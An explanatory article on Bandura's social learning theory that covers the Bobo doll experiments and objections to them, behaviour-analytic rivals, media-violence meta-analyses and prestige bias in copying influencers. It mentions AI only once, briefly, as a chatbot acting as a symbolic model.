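# Social learning theory and how people imitate influencers and AI systems

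## Bandura's account of learning by watching others

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, developed social learning theory from the 1960s on to explain how people acquire behaviour from one another. He argued that people learn much of what they do by watching others and seeing what happens to them, often without trying the behaviour at the time or being rewarded for it. Psychologists call this observational learning, and they call the person, character or machine being observed the model. This use of "model" is unrelated to the language models behind chatbots.

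Bandura (1971) began his argument in *Social Learning Theory*, a booklet whose title he reused for a 1977 book, with the problems of learning only by trial and error. Nobody teaches swimming or driving by letting beginners experiment and rewarding whatever works, because some of the errors would kill them. Probably no one could teach a child to speak by waiting for random sounds and rewarding the good ones, either. Yet learning theories at the time explained new behaviour mainly by its rewards and punishments.

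### Miller and Dollard's reward account

Neal Miller and John Dollard published the first substantial research on imitation, *Social Learning and Imitation*, in 1941. They held that people learn to imitate because they are rewarded for matching someone else's behaviour. For this to happen, the observer must want something, see an example of the behaviour, perform a matching response and receive a reward for it. In their experiments, a model always went to one of two boxes, and an observer who went to the same box got a reward. Observers learned to follow the model and continued to imitate in new situations and with new models.

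Bandura objected that nobody in these experiments learned to do anything new. The children could already walk to a box, and the model's choice only showed them which one to pick. A light above the right box would have worked at least as well. Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, similarly describes Miller and Dollard's leader as a signal that the follower has learned to respond to.

The deeper problem is that if a person must perform an act before a reward can strengthen it, reward cannot explain the first performance. Miller and Dollard could explain why someone does a familiar thing more often after seeing another person do it, but not how someone learns an act they have never performed.

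B. F. Skinner and other behaviourists explained imitation more simply, with a cue (the model's act), a matching response and a reward. Bandura responded with a common case in which someone watches an act, neither copies it nor receives a reward at the time, and performs it days or months later when the model is no longer there. The response and the reward are missing during the learning, and the cue is missing when the person finally performs the act. Behaviour analysts, who followed Skinner's approach, kept working on the problem. *Vicarious Learning Revisited* (1997), which offers a behaviour-analytic interpretation, lists the three facts that had turned social learning theorists away from reward-based accounts: people imitate without being rewarded themselves, they imitate after long delays, and they more readily imitate acts that brought the model a reward.

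Bandura held that people learn a new act, at least roughly, before they perform it. He noted that a researcher can find out whether a rat knows a maze only by running it through, but can ask a human for the sequence of left and right turns. Besides this thought experiment, he could cite studies in which observers watched unfamiliar acts without performing them, then described them accurately and often reproduced them without error on the first attempt.

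Bandura still thought reward could affect learning. An observer who expects a behaviour to be rewarded will watch it more closely and rehearse it more often, so the expectation affects learning before the observer acts. In Miller and Dollard's account, by contrast, reward strengthens a response the observer has already made. In one experiment, children watched a televised model in a darkened room with nothing else to look at. Those whom the researchers had promised a reward for correct imitation later imitated no more than the others. Bandura expected promised rewards to matter most where people can choose whom to watch, and the children in the darkened room had no such choice.

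### From watching to doing

Bandura split observational learning into four processes: attention, retention, production and motivation. Suppose a viewer who has never made a French omelette watches a short video of a cook making one. The cook stirs the eggs fast in hot butter, stops while the surface is still wet, tilts the pan and rolls the omelette onto a plate.

Attention determines the small part of what's on the screen that a viewer takes in. In *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication*, Bandura (2001) traced this selection partly to the observer's skills, preconceptions and values, and partly to how striking, attractive and useful the behaviour is. People's social circles also limit which models they can watch. In Bandura's earlier example, a member of a delinquent gang and a member of a Quaker group get very different opportunities to learn aggression. Within any group, people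 seek out models with appealing qualities and may ignore a more competent one who lacks them. A viewer who enjoys the cook's jokes in an omelette video but misses when the stirring stops won't learn how to make the omelette.

**Retention.** The viewer now has to store what she noticed so that it outlasts the video. Bandura said people store what they see as mental images and as words, and he thought words account for much of the speed of human observational learning. A route through a maze is easier to remember as "RLRRL" than as a mental picture of the walk. In the same way, "stir, stop while wet, tilt, roll" helps the viewer remember how to make the omelette. In experiments with children and adults, observers who turned what they saw into words, labels or vivid images remembered it better than those who simply watched or had their minds on something else. Rehearsal also helps, even when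 it is purely mental. The viewer may still forget what she saw, or remember it wrongly. By 2001 Bandura was describing recall as a reconstruction, which a person's existing beliefs and feelings could distort. A viewer convinced that runny eggs are dangerous may sincerely remember the cook waiting until the top was firm.

**Production.** Next the cook turns the stored idea into movement, compares the result with the idea and corrects the difference. This is easy if she already has the component skills, such as controlling a flame and moving a pan with one hand. Without them, she will know what to do but still get it wrong. Physical limits can also stop a learner. Bandura's example is a child who has learned to drive by watching but is too short to work the controls. The cook can see her results in the pan, but golfers and swimmers find correction harder because they cannot see their own movements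 and have to rely on bodily sensation or on what onlookers tell them.

**Motivation.** A viewer who can make the omelette may never make one. Bandura distinguished acquisition, which is learning a behaviour, from performance, which is carrying it out, and he named three kinds of incentive that lead from the first to the second. The first is a direct reward, such as the taste of the omelette. The second is what happens to other people. If the cook's guests are delighted, the viewer becomes more willing to try, which psychologists call vicarious reinforcement. The third is the person's own approval or disapproval, as when a vegan remembers every step but refuses to make the omelette. The viewer's self-efficacy, her belief that she can manage the task, also affects whether the guests' delight motivates her.

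Research on gender roles, like Bandura's well-known experiments with an inflatable Bobo doll, provides evidence for the gap between acquisition and performance. Bandura (1989) wrote in *Social Cognitive Theory* that children learn from models of both sexes but in daily life mostly display what they think suits their own. When researchers encourage them to show everything they have learned, they perform activities they ordinarily keep to themselves. Counting only spontaneous behaviour would therefore miss some of what the children had learned.

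The four processes do not run in strict sequence, since motivation can affect attention. Someone who already plans to cook for friends on Saturday, for example, will watch the video more carefully. The processes also explain why exposure to a model so often has no visible result. Bandura conceded that nearly everyone will eventually imitate a model who demonstrates repeatedly, tells people to copy, physically guides them and then gives them large rewards. He used the four processes to explain something harder, which is why modelling works in one case and fails in another. But because learning can fail at any of the four, a defender of the theory can explain away almost any negative result afterwards, unless the researcher measured attention and memory separately from behaviour.

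### Live and symbolic models

The omelette cook is a symbolic model, which means the observer learns from the cook through film, text, speech or a screen, whereas a live model would be in the same kitchen. Bandura held that the basic process is the same whether a demonstration is given in person, in pictures or in words, and he counted the instructions in a manual as verbal modelling. As children master language, words gradually replace demonstration as the preferred way of guiding behaviour, because they can describe acts that would be tedious to demonstrate.

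Bandura did not think that live, pictured and verbal models were equally effective. Words usually carry less information than a picture or a live performance, hold attention less well, and are least helpful to observers who lack the concepts to interpret them. A knot, for example, is hard to learn from a written description. The theory implies that people can learn behaviour from a figure on a screen or a page of text, but only experiments can show how strong the effect is compared with that of a person in the room.

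A live teacher changes a few people at a time, while a symbolic model, such as one on television, can pass the same behaviour to an enormous audience at once. Bandura observed that people travel the same routes and meet the same friends, so they see little of the world at first hand and form much of their picture of society from media that their own experience never corrects. In 1971 he expected that technology would soon let people call up almost any activity on a screen whenever they liked, much as online video did some three decades later. He thought parents and teachers might then lose some of their importance as models.

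### Learning a rule and applying it to new cases

Bandura held that modelling is more than mimicry, and he put a lot of effort into correcting critics, who often equated the two. Some skills, such as driving and arithmetic, do require close copying because they leave little room for improvisation. Many others are learned through what Bandura called abstract modelling, in which the observer extracts a rule from several examples and uses it to produce behaviour that the model never showed.

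Experiments on grammar show how researchers can detect whether children have learned a pattern from a model or only memorised the model's words. The model makes up passive sentences from a set of nouns and then leaves. The experimenter gives the children a different set of nouns and counts the passive sentences they make. Because the nouns have changed, no child can score by repeating what the model said. Young children with no formal knowledge of grammar still shifted their style towards the model's. Bandura cited similar results for moral judgements, willingness to wait for a larger reward and ways of seeking information.

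Bandura later broke abstract modelling into three steps: picking out what the examples have in common, combining it into a rule, and using the rule to produce something new. A viewer who has watched several egg dishes being cooked might arrive at the rule "take eggs off the heat before they look done" and apply it to a dish that none of the cooks made. This is easier when models think aloud while solving a problem, because observers can then learn the reasoning as well as the answer. Abstract modelling also partly explains originality, since observers usually combine parts of what several models do rather than copy one model entirely. Bandura suggested that siblings in the same family may grow up different partly because each combines a different set of parts.

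### What a model can change in an observer

Teaching is only one of the effects that Bandura attributed to models. His 2001 list has seven.

| Effect | What changes in the observer | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Gains a new skill, rule or way of thinking | A child picks up a sentence form from adult speech |
| Motivating | Comes to expect that an act will pay | A pupil practises more after a classmate's practice wins a prize |
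| Inhibiting | Holds back from a familiar act | A class goes quiet after the teacher punishes one talker |
| Disinhibiting | Loses restraint over a familiar act | Someone afraid of dogs strokes one after watching others do so unharmed |
| Prompting | Does something familiar and acceptable that he or she had no particular reason to do | One diner orders dessert and the others follow |
| Arousing emotion | Feels what the model feels, and may attach the feeling to a thing or person | A child learns to fear thunder from a frightened parent |
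| Shaping values and beliefs about reality | Changes his or her view of what is good, normal or common | Television stereotypes give viewers false ideas about an occupation |

Prompting and disinhibition are easy to confuse because in both the observer already knows the behaviour. Only in disinhibition was something holding the observer back. Ordering dessert because someone else did is an example of prompting, since there is no scruple to overcome. In disinhibition, the restraint may come from fear of other people's disapproval or from the observer's own conscience. Bandura called the ways people switch off their conscience moral disengagement.

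A single example can have several of these effects at once, and some can work against others. An observer who sees a model punished for a novel act learns both how to do it and a reason not to. Bandura's encyclopedia entry *Social Cognitive Theory and Media Effects* gives a political example. People elsewhere in Eastern Europe saw on television that mass protest had worked for East Germans, and they adopted the tactic. Chinese viewers watched soldiers arresting student activists after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, which was more likely to deter them from protesting. These events had no control group, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

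The 1971 version of the list included an effect that is missing from the 2001 version. Children who had seen a model hit a large doll with a mallet copied that act, but they also spent more time pounding other things with the mallet than children who had not seen anyone use it. The model had influenced them by drawing their attention to the mallet, so a rise in some behaviour after exposure to a model need not be copying.

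### From social learning theory to social cognitive theory

Bandura still called his approach social learning theory in his 1977 book. In *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986), he renamed it social cognitive theory to stress the importance of what people think, expect and believe about themselves. He kept the four processes and expanded the framework around them into what he called triadic reciprocal causation, in which the person, the person's behaviour and the environment all influence one another.

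Bandura described how each pair of influences interacts. What people believe and intend affects what they do, and the results of what they do change their beliefs. Surroundings shape people through example, instruction and persuasion, but people's age, looks or reputation also affect how others react to them before they have done anything. For example, classmates treat a child known for being tough differently from one they think is timid. People's behaviour also affects which surroundings they encounter and what those surroundings are like. A lecturer has no influence on students who skip the lecture, and aggressive people tend to create hostility wherever they go. Bandura added that the three influences need not be equally strong and that each takes time to act.

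If people choose what to watch according to tastes they already have, a survey showing that fans resemble the person they follow is weak evidence of imitation, because the resemblance may have come first. Distinguishing imitation from prior resemblance takes an experiment that assigns people a model to watch, or at least measurements from before they began following the person.

### Telling imitation from reward, conformity and advice

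Researchers who study animals have had to define imitation strictly because they cannot question their subjects. Zentall (2012), in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*, reserves the word for copying an act that would be improbable without the model and that no simpler process explains. In the clearest demonstration, Japanese quail watched another quail get food by either pecking a small metal plate or stepping on it. They then tended to use the same part of the body as the bird they had watched. Neither attention to the plate nor knowledge of how it works can explain this, because both groups had seen the plate do the same thing.

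Chimpanzees gave a different result with a peanut floating in a tube. Some saw a demonstrator raise the water level by spitting into the tube, and they did the same. But chimpanzees that had watched a human pour the water in were just as likely to spit. They had learned that adding water raises the peanut, and could use this without copying the demonstrator's action. Bandura's observational learning is broader than imitation in Zentall's sense because it includes rules and judgements, but the two-way design works equally well with people. Researchers can show each group a different way to reach the same end, then see whether the group uses the method its own model showed.

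Direct reinforcement is learning from the consequences of one's own acts. Someone who posts in an influencer's style and continues because the posts get likes is then learning from the likes. The first attempt, before anyone has rewarded it, can distinguish imitation from direct reinforcement. If the behaviour is already present, reward did not create it, though reward may well sustain it. This test is not enough when people learn only whom to follow. For that case, Zentall suggests a substitution like Bandura's light. Rats can learn to follow a trained leader to food in a maze, but if an arrow or a block of wood on a string could replace the leader, the leader was only a cue for where to go.

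Conformity is bringing one's behaviour or stated opinion into line with other people's, commonly to fit in or to avoid standing out. To distinguish conformity from learning, a researcher can observe how the person acts later, when alone and convinced that nobody will find out. Behaviour that depended on approval should fade, while behaviour that the person has learned and values for itself should persist. The test is less decisive when people agree with a group because they take its agreement as evidence, since they may go on holding the view in private. Bandura called this social verification, which means checking the soundness of one's views against what others believe. In such cases, a researcher has to vary how many people hold the view while keeping the example itself the same.

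Advice-taking is changing a particular judgement or choice because someone has recommended an answer. The adviser need not do anything that the other person could copy. A researcher can test whether the person has learned more than the answer by removing the adviser and setting a new problem, one that the old answer does not fit but the adviser's way of reasoning would. The grammar experiments used this design, with a fresh set of nouns. The boundary between advice and modelling is not always sharp, because Bandura counted written instructions as a form of modelling. By his definition, a chatbot that writes out the steps for an omelette is a symbolic model. If it tells a user which of two pans to buy, it has given advice, and it has taught the user something in Bandura's sense only once the user starts judging other pans the same way.

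## The Bobo doll experiments and the dispute over what they showed

Bandura's best-known evidence comes from three experiments, published in 1961, 1963 and 1965, in which nursery school children watched an adult attack an inflatable Bobo doll. In the first, he tested whether children would copy an adult's unusual behaviour in a new place after the adult had gone. In the other two, he varied how the children saw the adult and what happened to the adult afterwards.

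### The 1961 experiment

In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (1961), Bandura, Ross and Ross studied 36 boys and 36 girls, aged three to nearly six, at Stanford University's nursery school. The experimenter and a teacher rated how aggressive the children were with their classmates. The researchers then sorted the children into groups of three with similar ratings and randomly assigned one child from each group to see an aggressive adult, one to see a quiet adult and one to see no adult, so each condition had 24 children. Of the children who saw an adult, half saw a man and half saw a woman.

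Each child sat in a corner making pictures with potato prints and stickers. In the opposite corner, the adult had a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot Bobo doll. The quiet adult assembled the construction set and ignored the doll. The aggressive adult did the same for about a minute, then attacked the doll for the rest of the ten-minute session. Children punch such dolls without being shown how, so the adult also did things a child would be unlikely to invent, such as sitting on the doll and punching its nose, hitting its head with the mallet, throwing it in the air, and making remarks like "Sock him in the nose" and "Pow". Nobody told the children to watch, and they had no chance to try any of it themselves.

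The experimenter then took the child to a separate building, where she offered a fire engine, a jet plane and other attractive toys. After about two minutes she said she was saving these for other children. The researchers mildly frustrated all 72 children in this way to give each of them some reason to be aggressive, partly because earlier work suggested that watching aggression could make an observer less aggressive.

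For the next 20 minutes the child played in the room next door, whose toys included a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons and a tea set. The experimenter stayed at a desk in the corner doing paperwork, because some children would not have stayed alone. An observer behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behaviour in 240 five-second intervals.

All but two of the 24 children who had seen the attack performed some of the adult's distinctive acts. About 70 per cent of the children who had not seen it performed none.

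| Behaviour | Children | Saw aggressive woman | Saw aggressive man | Saw no adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied physical aggression | Girls | 5.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| | Boys | 12.4 | 25.8 | 2.0 |
| Copied verbal aggression | Girls | 13.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| | Boys | 4.3 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| Punching the doll | Girls | 6.3 | 16.5 | 11.7 |
| | Boys | 18.9 | 11.9 | 15.7 |
| Aggressive gun play | Girls | 1.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
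| | Boys | 7.3 | 15.9 | 14.3 |

Boys who saw the aggressive man averaged 25.8 copied physical acts, compared with 2.0 for boys who saw no adult. But ordinary punching and gun play did not differ reliably between the conditions. Children who had seen the attack showed reliably more aggression of their own invention, such as new insults, than children who had watched the quiet adult, but not reliably more than children who had seen no adult. The 1961 experiment is therefore strong evidence that children learned particular acts, but much weaker evidence that seeing an attack made them more aggressive in general.

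The children also copied behavior that wasn't aggressive. About a third of those who had seen the attack repeated the adult's harmless comments, such as "He sure is a tough fella", while none of the other children did. The quiet adult had some influence too. Children who had watched that adult spent more than twice as long sitting without touching any toy as those who had watched the attack.

Bandura and colleagues had predicted that boys would copy more than girls, especially from a man. Boys did copy more of the physical aggression, but not the verbal aggression. Some children evidently had views on who should behave this way. One said of the woman, "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies", while another said he wanted to "sock like Al", the man.

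The experiment was also relevant to the psychoanalytic idea of "identification with the aggressor", which held that children adopt the behaviour of a threatening person to relieve their own fear. The adults in the experiment were more or less neutral and threatened nobody, but the children still copied them. Bandura and colleagues thought that watching might be enough for children to imitate aggression, but said that researchers should compare models whom children fear, like or feel neutral about.

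### Live, filmed and cartoon models in 1963

In *Learning through modeling*, a reading taken from his 1973 book on aggression, Bandura described how he and his colleagues tested whether children imitate a model less as the model becomes more remote from real life. Some children watched adults attack the Bobo doll in person, others saw a film of the same adults doing the same things, and a third group saw the model dressed as a cartoon cat on a television screen. Bandura compared them with children who saw no model and with children who saw a film of calm adults who left the aggressive toys alone. He included the calm film because just seeing a mallet and a doll might have made children want to play with them later.

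Children copied the distinctive acts of the filmed adults as much as those of the live ones, but copied the cat somewhat less. All three groups showed similar total aggression, well above that of the children who saw a calm model or none. Bandura concluded that the cat taught specific acts less effectively but weakened children's inhibitions against aggression just as much. Total aggression includes the copied acts, but copying alone cannot explain the total for children who watched the cat. They copied less than the other two groups, so they must have made up the difference with aggression that the cat had not shown them.

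The results also counted against catharsis, the idea that watching violence lets viewers work off aggressive feelings. Some teaching materials misreport how live and filmed models compared. According to Psychology of Learning's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*, a university textbook chapter, children copied a model on video less than one who was present, but in Bandura's account, this was true only of the cartoon.

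### Rewarding and punishing the model in 1965

In 1965 Bandura showed 66 children an adult attacking the doll. Each child saw one of three endings. In the first, a second adult called the attacker a strong champion and gave the attacker sweets and soft drinks. In the second, the second adult called the attacker a big bully and spanked the attacker with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, nothing happened to the attacker.

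Each child then spent time in a room with the doll and no instructions. Children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the acts than the others, and the gap was larger among girls. Children who had seen the reward copied about as much as those who had seen no consequence. Next, the experimenter offered the children stickers and juice for each of the adult's acts they reproduced, and the three groups now reproduced equal amounts, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso.

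This second test separates acquisition from performance. If seeing the punishment had prevented children from learning the acts, offering them juice a few minutes later could not have led them to perform those acts. They must have known how during the first test and held back. Children who had seen the reward or no consequence also reproduced more acts once they were offered an incentive, so the first test had underestimated what they knew too.

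The experiment could not test Bandura's view that expecting a reward improves attention, because the reward or punishment came after the attack, too late to affect how closely the children watched it. The second test also combined a reward with a direct request from an adult, so a child who had been afraid of a scolding now had both permission and a reason to act. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed, but in either case the child must already have learned the acts.

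### Objections to the experiments

A Bobo doll is made to be hit and bounces back up, so critics have doubted whether hitting it counts as aggression. This is a weak objection to the claim that children learned by watching the adult. Bandura and colleagues knew that children would punch the doll anyway, so they left simple punches out of the imitation score. A child who sits on the doll, punches its nose and repeats the adult's phrases has learned something specific, whether or not it counts as aggression. But the objection is a good one against treating the results as evidence about violence. No child in these experiments had an opportunity to hurt anyone, and a child who would never hit a classmate might still hit a doll with a mallet.

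The doll was also a novelty. The British psychologist Guy Cumberbatch reported in 1990 that children who had never met a Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to imitate the attack as children who had. Novelty alone cannot explain the original results, because the children who watched a calm adult with the doll in view, or saw no adult, rarely performed the distinctive acts. But it probably increased the amount of imitation, since a child who doesn't know what a toy is for has more reason to follow an adult's example than one who already has her own way of playing with it. The large averages from 1961 are therefore a poor guide to how much people copy when they already know what to do.

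The children may also have done what they thought the adults wanted. The experimenter had invited the model to join in "the game", and in the later room she sat a few feet away and did not object to anything. Bandura and colleagues suggested that an adult who behaves aggressively may signal to a child that aggression is allowed. They answered that permission alone would release whatever aggression a child already had, whereas these children reproduced the adult's unusual sequence. This is a good argument that the children learned from the adult, but it does not establish why they chose to perform what they had learned, and wanting to please the adults remains a plausible motive. The researchers could have ruled it out only by watching children who believed that no adult would ever know.

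Dividing the children by their own sex, the model's sex and the model's behaviour left only six in each group. The average of 25.8 therefore comes from six boys, and one or two very energetic children could have changed it a lot. The main comparison avoids this problem because it uses all 24 children in each condition. The conclusions about men and women as models are less secure, because they depend on these small groups and on just one man and one woman. The researchers admitted that their comparisons of subgroups were likely to pick up chance differences, and that something about these two people other than their sex might have mattered. All the children came from a single university nursery.

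The scoring was also a problem, because the male model scored all 72 sessions and knew which children had watched him. Psychology of Learning therefore wrongly describes the raters as blind to condition. A second observer independently scored half of the children, and the two agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. But the imitated acts were so distinctive that anyone could guess that a child sitting on the doll and shouting "Pow" had seen the attack, so the scorers' agreement does not fully protect against bias. Still, it takes little interpretation to see whether a child hit a doll with a mallet, and a biased scorer would have struggled to produce a gap as large as the one in the main comparison.

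For anyone worried about the effects of violence, the most serious limit is that Bandura tested the children within minutes of the demonstration, so the experiments could not show lasting effects. ShortCutsTV (2017) explains in teaching material on Bandura's work that such effects are hard to study because researchers cannot control everything else that influences a child over several years, and because it would be unethical to try to make children permanently more aggressive. Suzuki and Lucas (2010) tried to get around these problems by studying animals, and found that rats repeatedly exposed to other rats' aggression became more aggressive themselves. This shows that watching can have lasting effects in one species, but it does not help much in estimating them for children watching a screen.

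### Whether a rewarded model is a cue or a reinforcer

Behaviour analysts accept that children act differently after seeing a model rewarded, but they reject Bandura's term for this, vicarious reinforcement. Cigales (1995) set out their case in *Vicarious Reinforcement Is a Result of Earlier Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at Florida International University. A reinforcer is a consequence of a person's own act that makes them more likely to repeat it. The model's reward comes before the observer has acted, so by definition it cannot reinforce the observer's behaviour. It can be a cue, because children have often seen another child earn something, copied that child and earned it too. They learn from this that when they see someone rewarded, copying will be rewarded as well.

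Children also copy acts that nobody has rewarded them for copying, which is an obvious difficulty for this account. Behaviour analysts reply that rewarding some imitation can strengthen imitation in general. In one study that Cigales described, Poulson and Kymissis had mothers show ten-month-old infants 15 different actions with toys. The mothers praised the infants for copying ten of the actions and never for copying the other five, yet the infants came to copy all 15 more often. Bandura thought such results revealed little about later learning. In his view, only delayed imitation requires the observer to have stored anything. He compared it to drawing a car from memory, and immediate imitation to drawing a car parked in front of you.

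Cigales noticed a pattern in the mixed earlier evidence on observed rewards. In experiments where children watched first and acted afterwards, seeing a reward usually led to more copying. In experiments where two children worked side by side and an adult rewarded only one, the other often tried hard at first and then gave up. When Ollendick and colleagues did this with pairs of preschoolers solving puzzles, the unrewarded children said things like "Look at me too" and "I quit". Seeing another child rewarded should have kept them going if it acted as a reinforcer. A cue should stop working once a child finds that it no longer predicts anything, and this seems to be what happened. The children may also have felt that the arrangement was unfair, which would produce the same decline.

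Cigales then ran two experiments with preschool children in the Miami area. In the first, with 32 children in pairs, each child chose between a green and a yellow paper shape 20 times without feedback. Cigales made one colour the correct answer, usually the one the children had chosen less often. One child in each pair then made 40 more choices while the other watched, and an adult praised correct answers and gently rejected wrong ones. Both children then chose 20 more times without feedback. Those who had received the praise went from 40 to 86 per cent correct, and those who had only watched went from 41 to 79 per cent, almost as large a gain.

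The second experiment, with 48 children, compared the effects of observation and personal experience. Every child took a turn choosing a colour with feedback and a turn watching a partner. In half of the pairs, the adult praised both children for the same colour. In the other half, the adult praised one child for green and the other for yellow. In the final test, children who had been praised for the same colour as their partner chose that colour 87 per cent of the time. Children who had been praised for a different colour from their partner chose their own colour 75 per cent of the time. The overall difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. On average, children did not abandon the colour that had worked for them after seeing a partner praised for the other one. Cigales took this as evidence that an observed reward has an effect only when it fits what the child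 has already experienced.

The results were more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Whether the partner's colour matched the child's own mattered only among children who had their own turn before watching. Cigales could not explain this interaction. Watching may have weakened what children had learned from their own turn, but only if they watched last, just before the test. Cigales also acknowledged that no group saw a partner choose a colour without being praised. Without such a group, it is unclear whether the watchers in the first experiment responded to the partner's reward or just to the partner's choices.

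A cleaner result would still not have decided much between the two theories. Bandura held that observers use a model's reward to predict what will happen to themselves, and anyone making such a prediction should trust their own experience over another person's. Both sides therefore expect children to stay with the colour that worked. They disagree about why seeing someone else rewarded influences children. Behaviour analysts say it must be because copying was rewarded in the past, and Cigales conceded that an experimenter cannot control what a preschooler has learned before arriving. The task also required only pointing at one of two shapes, which every child could already do, so Bandura's complaint about Miller and Dollard's boxes applies here too. Nor does the result bear on the 1961 finding that children can learn an unfamiliar sequence by watching.

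In the 1965 experiment, children who saw the model rewarded copied about as much as those who saw no consequence, while those who saw the model punished copied less. In this respect the cue account fits the results better than the common summary that rewarding a model increases imitation. Walters, Parke and Cane found the same pattern that year when they told boys not to touch some toys and then showed them a film of another boy disobeying. Boys who saw him punished disobeyed less than boys who saw no film, but boys who saw him rewarded did not disobey more. In a nursery or laboratory, where children expect adults to enforce rules, the absence of punishment may be enough of a cue that an act is safe.

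### From the doll to violent media

Children in the 1965 experiment learned the attack whether or not they saw the attacker get into trouble, so punishing the villain at the end of a film or television programme may not stop children from learning the violence. Psychology of Learning goes further and suggests that violent media may build up a store of aggressive behaviour for later use. The experiment is not enough to support that claim, because Bandura got the children to show what they had learned within minutes and by offering treats, a reward children rarely get for violence.

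To study effects over years, researchers have to follow people outside the laboratory. Leonard Eron and Rowell Huesmann reported in 1986 that boys who watched the most violent television at age eight were more likely to be convicted of serious crimes as adults. But aggressive boys may prefer violent programmes, or something else, such as a neglectful home, may lead to both the viewing and the crime. Measuring aggression at the start helps with the first problem, but researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure.

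Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have narrowed the range of estimates but have not settled the dispute. In 2018, Prescott, Sargent and Hull combined 24 studies of violent video games that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. After adjusting for the players' initial aggression, they found a standardised effect on later physical aggression of about 0.11, which fell to about 0.08 when they adjusted for other differences. In 2020, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson pooled 28 such studies and found a correlation of about 0.06. On both scales, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of 0.1 would account for one per cent of the variation in aggression between people.

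Kim examined media violence more broadly in a 2024 meta-analysis. According to Psychology of Learning, Kim found that the effects were real but smaller than earlier meta-analyses had suggested, and that publication bias might have inflated the older figures. Publication bias arises when journals accept studies showing an effect more readily than studies showing none, so a summary of published work overstates the effect.

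The two teams' estimates, 0.06 and 0.08, are close, but the teams drew opposite conclusions. Prescott and colleagues saw support for the view that violent games increase aggression, while Drummond and colleagues thought the relationship too small to be meaningful. Part of the disagreement is about importance, since an effect that is negligible for any one child could still matter across many millions of players. The disagreement about cause is harder to resolve, because a relationship this weak could be a small true effect or could reflect differences in temperament and family that nobody measured well enough. Pooling more studies of the same kind will not show which. The evidence is enough to rule out large effects on the typical child, but not to show that the effect is zero.

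Researchers also disagree about what to count as aggression. In a 2023 review of violence on screens, Rojas-Jara and colleagues found consistent links with aggressive thoughts but more variable links with aggressive behaviour. A summary that includes both therefore looks more alarming than one restricted to physical attacks. Averages may also hide differences between children. In a 2024 study from China, Guo and colleagues reported that exposure to media violence predicted later aggression, but the strength of the link depended on parents' involvement and whether children had learned to think critically about media.

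Much of the evidence now comes from video games, which are an awkward test of Bandura's theory because they combine any observational learning with rehearsal and direct reward. Unlike a television viewer, who watches someone else fight, a player carries out the attacks, practises them hundreds of times and earns points for each success. If violent games do make some players slightly more aggressive, that would not show that watching a model caused the change.

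## Why people copy influencers

In the Bobo doll experiments, the researchers decided which adult each child would watch. People on social media choose their models from millions of accounts, although the platform's software selects much of what they see. Many of the most watched accounts belong to influencers, who build a following by posting about their lives, skills or tastes and often earn money by promoting products to their followers. To copy an influencer, people must first notice that person among all the others and find the example worth following.

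### What makes a model worth copying

Bandura expected people to copy a model more when the model has high status, is attractive or resembles them, when the behaviour looks useful, and when several people do the same thing. He thought a model's example prompts people to act when it has been a good sign that doing the same will be rewarded.

Attractiveness helps mostly by holding the observer's attention. The other features change what the observer expects to happen. A novice runner who sees an Olympic champion finish a marathon learns little about her own chances, but seeing an unfit colleague finish one suggests that she could too. If five colleagues finish, she has less reason to think the first was lucky. Advertisers use the same features when they hire admired people, show ordinary people getting impressive results with a product, or fill a beer commercial with a cheerful crowd.

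Most stars have high status but live nothing like their fans. Influencers come closer to combining status with similarity, since someone with two million followers can still film in an untidy kitchen. Healthy Eating Research's policy brief *Kid Influencer Marketing* (2022) reports that consumers see influencers as everyday people, and so find them more relatable and trustworthy than mainstream celebrities.

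Most experiments on observational learning assign participants someone to watch, so they cannot show whom participants would have chosen. In *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?*, Morishita, Murawski and colleagues (2025) let participants choose. Participants first watched two partners play a game whose three options paid out 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the time. One partner mostly settled on the best option, while the other kept switching. Participants then chose which partner to watch in a new round, where they could see whether that partner's choices paid out but not whether their own did.

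In the main experiment, most of the 55 participants preferred the steady partner. The researchers had expected them to prefer the erratic one, whose switching reveals more about all three options without the watcher having to try them. Those who favoured the steady partner also tended to imitate more. The best predictor of participants' choice was how well the partner had performed, which fits Bandura's emphasis on usefulness. However, the participants could see every win and loss, while people watching an investment influencer see only those the influencer decides to post.

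### Prestige bias

When results are visible, people can copy whoever does best, which researchers call success bias. But information about success is often ambiguous, and learners then have to rely on other signs, as *Formalising prestige bias* (2024) explains. Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an influential account of these signs in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They argued that natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. These learners would also flatter the people they copied so they could stay close to them.

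Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others already defer to or pay attention to. A newcomer may be unable to tell a skilled hunter from a lucky one, but can see whose company the other hunters seek and use that to decide whom to copy. Henrich and Gil-White distinguished prestige from dominance, because people give way to a bully out of fear but defer to a prestigious person by choice.

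This shortcut works only if prestige goes with skill. The two partly go together among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence, describes a study in which Hadza hunters with better reputations aimed more accurately, could pull a bow harder and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Prestige can outlast the usefulness of the skill behind it. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, good hunters still earn respect, but schooling and fluent Spanish now predict who has influence in village meetings.

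Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi tested prestige bias by asking adults to design virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. Participants could improve their own design or copy one of four others. For the first two seasons they saw how long people had spent looking at each design, and they were more likely to copy those that had attracted more attention. In the third season they also saw how well each design had scored. They still relied on attention about as much as on the scores, even though attention was unrelated to success in this experiment.

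People may have formed this habit over two seasons in which they had no other information. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) got results closer to the theory. People in their online task relied on prestige mainly when they could not see directly how successful others were. But social media users have had years of practice at noticing follower counts, so habit may describe their behavior too.

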